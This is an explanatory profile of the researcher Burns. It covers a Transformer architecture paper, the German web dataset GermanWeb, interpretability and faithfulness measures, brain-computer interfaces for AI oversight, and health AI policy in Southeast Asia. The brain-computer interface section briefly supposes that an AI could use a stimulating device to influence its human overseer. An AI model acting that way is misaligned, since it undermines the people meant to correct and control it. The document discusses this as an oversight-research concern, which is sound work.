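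The best evidence at this scale comes from a harder version of the name test. Each prompt had 25 sentences that placed pairs of people in different locations, followed by an unfinished sentence in which one member of a pair gave something to the other. The model had to find the right pair and name the recipient. Over 1,000 prompts, the modified model did clearly better. This fits the idea that the shortcut helps with in-context learning in particular, but the test used the same two models, so chance differences in training could still explain the result.

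Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far their results generalise, and that the gains on standard benchmarks are modest and limited to certain tasks. They call their implementation naive and say they did not weigh its benefits against its drawbacks or study its effects on tasks unrelated to in-context learning.

Zhanchao Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar design, value residual learning, in late 2024. It adds the first layer's values to those of every later layer, whereas Burns and colleagues connect each layer to the one before it. The two designs make the same connection in a two-layer network. Zhou and colleagues reported that their version could match a standard Transformer's loss with fewer parameters or less training data. This supports the general idea of passing values forward, but Burns and colleagues saw almost no change in loss, so results for one design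 may not apply to the other. The main text of the paper by Burns and colleagues does not compare the two.

The paper also proposes an experiment on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Some signals there pass from an area called CA3 to CA1 through CA2, while others go directly from CA3 to CA1. Burns and colleagues suggest disabling different proportions of the direct connections and testing recognition of object pairs. They expect the damage to impair learning from recent examples but not recall of pairs learned long before.

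### Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb

The billion-parameter experiment was already linked to Aleph Alpha through Björn Deiseroth, a researcher there whom the paper acknowledges for computing support. Its models have the same size and training length as those that Burns, Deiseroth and six others used to test *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, a project that addresses a shortage of German data. German makes up less than 1.4% of FineWeb2, a widely used collection of web text in over 1,000 languages, and FineWeb2 as a whole is less than a fifth the size of its English counterpart.

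GermanWeb consists of 78 billion words of newly filtered web text, 235 billion from FineWeb2, and 329 billion of synthetic text. These add up to 642 billion, but the total in the abstract is 628 billion.

For the new web text, Burns and colleagues started with 10.9 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing blocked sites and pages that were not in German left 664 million. Rules about content reduced this to 376 million. For example, a document had to have more than 50 words, could not consist largely of repeated lines, and had to contain at least two of 15 common German words such as "der" and "und". The word list has to suit the language. *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, Hartel and Dürr's later account of Aleph Alpha's data work, reports that the usual English list would reject more than 87% of German documents, compared with 0.6% for the German list. The team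 then removed exact and near duplicates, which left 152 million documents, or 1.4% of the original number.

The team sorted the FineWeb2 text by quality, using small models trained to recognise good grammar, educational value and a resemblance to questions or instructions. Mistral Nemo, an existing language model, graded 600,000 documents on content, language and spelling to provide the training data for educational value. The team then gave each document a score of up to 20 points and put the best 12% in the top category.

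This scoring system favours text that resembles questions or instructions, because a document needs 12 points to reach the top category and can get at most 10 from grammar and educational value. The examples used to define this resemblance included questions from MMLU, an English test of academic and professional knowledge, and the team later evaluated the data with a German translation of MMLU. The filter therefore partly selects for similarity to the test. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the top category did best on other benchmarks.

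The team also used Mistral Nemo to generate the synthetic text by reworking FineWeb2 documents. They used five prompts, one each for rephrasing a document, rewriting it in the style of an encyclopedia, condensing it, turning it into questions and answers, and extracting a list of facts. They stopped at five because earlier research had found that repeating the same data brings little benefit after about four passes, and they expected a similar limit for rewritten versions.

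To test the dataset, Burns and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on about 84 billion tokens from each source. Models trained on the new web text, the synthetic text or the top category of FineWeb2 all scored higher on average than those trained on a random sample of FineWeb2. The averages, which the paper shows only in charts, lie roughly between 28% and 36%. Guessing would mostly score about 25%, so even the best models could answer few of the questions reliably. The first version of the paper also tested an equal mixture of the three parts, and models trained on it scored higher than those trained on FineWeb2 too.

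The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters using a design from Aleph Alpha that reads words as bytes. Most language models use a tokeniser, which splits text into common pieces, and this can favour datasets that resemble the text used to build it. The byte-based design avoids that bias. There were three comparisons:

- Synthetic text against random FineWeb2, with about 63 billion words each.
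- New web text against random FineWeb2, with about 150 billion words each.
- Synthetic text against an equal mixture of FineWeb2 and selected sources such as Wikipedia and parliamentary transcripts, with 60 billion German words each, after training on English.

GermanWeb had the higher average score in all three comparisons and won 11 of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the data improve on unfiltered FineWeb2, especially as the result held for two model designs. However, the conclusion that all three parts of GermanWeb beat FineWeb2 even with selected sources added is too strong, because the team compared only the synthetic text with that mixture. The team also trained each 8-billion-parameter model only once, so chance may have affected the smaller differences.

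It is less clear what the synthetic text improves. In the smaller models, much of its advantage came from the translated MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test. One of the five prompts also asked Mistral Nemo to write multiple-choice questions, so the models may have learned more facts or just become more familiar with the format. Burns and colleagues themselves ask whether synthetic data could be "gaming" popular evaluations.

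Newer German datasets are of similar size, but comparisons of quality are scarce. Hartel and Dürr list six open collections that total 1.94 trillion tokens, including considerable overlap. The largest are the German part of HPLT 3.0, with 609 billion tokens, and KletterMix, a machine translation of an English dataset, with 500 billion. Hartel and Dürr put GermanWeb's synthetic text at roughly 1 trillion tokens, but for the other datasets they count four bytes as a token. By that measure, the synthetic text would be closer to 600 billion tokens if a German word and its following space take seven or eight bytes. With either figure, it is at least about as large as the largest collection on the list.

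A larger dataset does not always produce a better model. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik write that developers working in languages such as German must choose between training once on a large amount of lightly filtered text and training repeatedly on a smaller, better selection. Synthetic text partly solves this problem, but Hartel and Dürr point out that rewriting a document adds no new knowledge. Translation does add some, though a model trained mostly on translated English may learn to write in German about largely American subjects.

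Aleph Alpha has since built a new filtering system that has produced about 1.3 trillion tokens of German web text. Unlike GermanWeb, whose web data stop in February 2025, the system can add new pages as Common Crawl releases them. The company has also written its own German tests, because Hartel and Dürr found that the open ones covered too few realistic tasks and were not sensitive enough to show the value of better German data. The GermanWeb results come from open tests of this kind, all translated from English.

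## What has Burns said and published about AI safety and governance?

While working on Transformers at Cornell in 2024, Burns also spoke and wrote about AI safety. This work includes two talks for the Foresight Institute, a co-written paper on how to judge explanations of AI models, and a paper on health policy in Southeast Asia.

### What brains and artificial networks can teach each other

In the talk *At the Interface of AI Safety and Neuroscience*, Burns argued that each field can help the other. The talk is undated but probably took place in the first half of 2024, because Burns's biography for the event lists Timaeus as a recent affiliation and March 2024 as the start date at Cornell.

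The argument is that artificial networks let researchers study intelligence in far more detail than brains do. Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain at a time, so they build theories from incomplete data. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and the activity of every unit, change one of them, and run the same input again. In return, Burns said, neuroscience offers methods and concepts that AI safety researchers have explored relatively little. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, also calls for AI safety research that draws on many disciplines.

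Burns named entrenching biases and spreading misinformation as present-day risks of AI systems. Burns also said that future risks could be existential, a term that usually means human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The abstract gives no probability for this and no account of how it might happen.

Access to every part of a system does not guarantee understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running three old video games, where they could observe every transistor. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Those transistors did simple, general jobs such as adding numbers, but a similar result in a brain might suggest a region dedicated to that game. This is a problem for Burns's hope that neuroscience methods will help AI safety, although it also supports the idea of testing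 such methods on fully observable systems.

Methods designed for artificial networks also need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the expected benefits, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, told the podcast Brain Inspired (*Brain-like AGI Safety*) that understanding an advanced AI's thoughts in full detail would be wonderful, but he was pessimistic that researchers would manage it.

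### Reading a Transformer as a memory

Burns's example of neuroscience helping AI safety was associative memory, which researchers now use to interpret Transformers. The approach treats part of a network as a store of linked patterns and looks for which cue retrieves what. Suppose a weight matrix stores two facts:

W = Paris × Franceᵀ + Tokyo × Japanᵀ.

Each name stands for a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the ᵀ means the vector is written as a row. If the vectors for France and Japan have length 1 and their dot product is 0, multiplying W by France gives Paris × 1 + Tokyo × 0, which is Paris. A researcher who knows the cues can therefore read the facts out of the matrix. The residual value stream paper instead used a memory model to change a Transformer's design.

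However, any matrix can be written as a sum of such pairs, usually in infinitely many ways, so finding a set of pairs does not show that the network uses them. Researchers also need to intervene on the network. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues treated certain layers of a language model as an associative memory and edited individual facts, making the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit, so the memory view was less reliable for locating knowledge than for changing it.

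### Developmental interpretability

Burns's example of AI research helping neuroscience was developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training. Timaeus, where Burns worked only briefly, developed this research programme with collaborators. The researchers hope to detect important changes as they happen, including the appearance of dangerous abilities or goals, instead of having to analyse a network after training.

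The programme draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistical learning theory that Sumio Watanabe developed. One of its main quantities is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. For example, if a network has two weights and its loss (a measure of error) is w1² + w2², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. If the loss is only w1², and w2 can take any value from −1 to 1, the good weights form a strip with area 4√ε. Making ε four times smaller makes the disc's area four times smaller but only halves the strip's. The learning coefficients are the powers of ε, 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in that its weights need less precise values.

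The theory predicts that learning can happen in sudden steps. After n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose a rough solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.08 and λ = 30. The rough solution wins until about 9,100 examples, when the learner switches to the accurate one. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, several of them at Timaeus, used estimates of the learning coefficient to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which words commonly follow one another, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence by copying from earlier in the input.

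Burns suggested applying these ideas to two phenomena in brains. Perceptual invariance is the ability to recognise something despite changes in, for example, its position or lighting. Representational drift is a gradual change in the set of neurons that respond to something familiar. Carl Schoonover and colleagues reported in 2021 that the responses to smells in one part of a mouse's brain changed so much over a month that the original patterns were almost useless for identifying the smells. The strip could explain drift, because w2 can move along it without affecting performance. To study invariance, researchers could look for the stage of training at which a network acquires it, then look for a similar stage in animals.

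These ideas are hard to test in a brain, because estimating a learning coefficient requires the network's weights and its loss, and neuroscientists have neither for a brain. This lack of access makes artificial networks attractive to study, but it also makes the results hard to apply to biology. The formula also describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, and nobody knows exactly what procedure brains follow. Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not even explain why artificial networks perform well on new data. He thinks it explains why they favour certain simple solutions, but not why those solutions suit real problems.

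### Judging explanations without a known answer

Interpretability can only make AI safer if its explanations are right, which is hard to check because nobody has an independent list of what a model used to reach its output. Suppose a model labels a photograph "wolf" and an explanation highlights the snow in the background. The explanation may look wrong, but it is faithful if the model relied on the snow.

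*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general measure of faithfulness. Burns was the third of six authors on the paper, which the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD dates to 10 February 2025. Existing tests often disturb a model or its input, for example by hiding the pixels an explanation highlights, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But Höhne writes in *Explaining4.0*, a report on the German research project behind the paper, that one test may rank an explanation method best while another ranks it worst.

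The new measure, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), compares how much a disturbance changes the model's behaviour with how much it changes the explanation. If three disturbances change the behaviour by 1, 2 and 6 units, a faithful explanation should change least for the first and most for the last, rather than by the same amount each time.

The comparison depends on how researchers measure change. The spaces that a network learns are curved, so a straight-line distance can understate how far apart two points are, just as a tunnel through the Earth is shorter than any route over its surface. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier tests overlooked this, and they correct for it using differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. They also produced a more efficient version, Fast-GEF.

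Hedström and colleagues used GEF to compare very different methods on text, images and tables. Some methods approximate a model's behaviour near one input with a simple formula, while others generate images that show what a part of a network responds to. They also tested language models that explain another model's output, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people may find easier to interpret. The main achievement is a single measure that can score all of these. The journal certified the paper for its value as a survey.

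Researchers using a single measure must still choose a type of disturbance. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models and found that this choice could shift a faithfulness score by up to 44 percentage points. It also compared each explanation with random ones to check whether it scored better than chance. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024), written by a team that included two of Burns's co-authors, had already pointed out that users must choose many settings for these tests without a right answer to guide them. GEF removes one of these choices because it needs no threshold, but others remain.

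Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, arguing that the field must define a correct explanation before it can use explanations for quality control. Matching changes are not enough, because an "explanation" that repeated the model's output would change exactly in step with it and explain nothing. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a 2026 position paper, also puts definitions first, and adds that tools for explaining finished models have had little impact on their intended users. GEF has not ended the disagreement between tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) provides a common way to describe the tests by what they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores.

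### Brain–computer interfaces for human oversight

Burns has also considered brain–computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to control AI. These devices read signals from the brain and send them to a machine, and some can also stimulate the brain. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, another talk for Foresight, Burns explored whether they could help people oversee an AI in real time, intervene faster and align it better with human aims. The talk concerned general or superintelligent AI within five years, but it is undated, so the start of that period is unclear.

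A simple version already exists. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people watching a robot sort objects. If the system detected the signal that people produce when they notice a mistake, the robot switched its choice without the person needing to speak or press a button.

Burns treated it as an open question whether such oversight was technically and economically feasible, and wanted to produce a research roadmap. Burns mentioned no other reservations in the abstract, but there are several, including the limited speed of human thought. In 2025 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in information, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second, and argued that a brain implant would not help much because the limit is in the brain itself. This doesn't rule out Burns's idea, since a command to stop needs only one bit. However, the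 overseer must first understand what the AI is doing, and an interface may not make that any faster.

In *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, a group at a 2023 Foresight Institute workshop listed limited access to human data, a shortage of funding and a lack of testable hypotheses as practical obstacles, but thought early experiments would be fairly cheap. The technology could also increase the risks it is meant to reduce. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill* (2026), Bain, McCay and Singh suggested that data from these devices could improve models of the brain, which AI developers might then use to build more capable systems. A device that can stimulate an overseer's brain could also let an AI, or whoever controls it, influence the overseer.

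### Health security in Southeast Asia

Burns's most detailed work on governance concerns public health, which was also the subject of the earlier fellowship in Geneva. *Generative AI Policy and Governance Considerations for Health Security in Southeast Asia* (Burns, 2024) examines how AI could help a region of about 691 million people prevent and respond to health emergencies. Burns posted the paper as a preprint on 3 November 2024, and a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it that year. In the paper, Burns thanked the organisers of an AI governance course for their support.

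The paper covers uses such as screening possible drugs, supporting diagnosis and answering patients' questions. It also warns that AI could help states, violent extremists or careless people develop or use biological weapons. One proposed defence combines AI with cryptography to limit the synthesis of dangerous DNA.

Most of the policy analysis concerns a voluntary guide to AI governance that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in 2024. The guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and Burns applied each one to health. For example, doctors need to understand how a diagnostic system reaches its conclusions, and the system should support their judgement instead of replacing it. Burns found that the guide largely matched international norms but did not explicitly address sustainability.

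Part of this gap is environmental. Burns recommended adding environmental sustainability as an explicit principle for generative AI in health security, because new data centres can use scarce water, increase emissions and destroy habitats. Habitat loss and climate change can help diseases pass from animals to people. Data centres could also strain the electricity grid and cause power cuts in hospitals. Burns cites research for the individual steps but does not estimate how much AI would add to these risks, so it is hard to tell how much priority they deserve. The risk to the grid is the easiest to act on, since planners can check it before approving a data centre.

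The other part is social and economic. A new tool can fail because overworked staff have no time to learn it, or because nobody nearby can repair it. Burns therefore argued that a simpler tool that local people can maintain is often better than an advanced one. This also shapes the advice to researchers:

- Build language models that suit local languages and cultures, and prefer low-power models that run on the user's device for critical uses, since electricity and internet access can be unreliable.
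- Use AI to generate extra medical data for rare and neglected diseases, but work with medical experts and test carefully, because small original datasets can introduce bias.
- Develop tools for forecasting, local health advice and live interpretation between languages, to help officials communicate and manage supplies.

A region-wide guide may be a weak way to achieve this, because adding a principle to a voluntary guide would not oblige any government or company to act. *Communities of Practice can be used to Address Challenges to Regulation* (2025), a paper at the same workshop a year later, argues that a "one-size-fits-all" approach cannot work in such a varied region. It proposes a network through which regulators, developers and health workers would share knowledge, create standards together and test new systems under supervision. The two proposals are compatible, since Burns also wanted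 AI to fit local conditions, but the network would help people work out what a shared principle requires in each country. ASEAN has since released an expanded guide that focuses on generative AI, according to *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Brookings).
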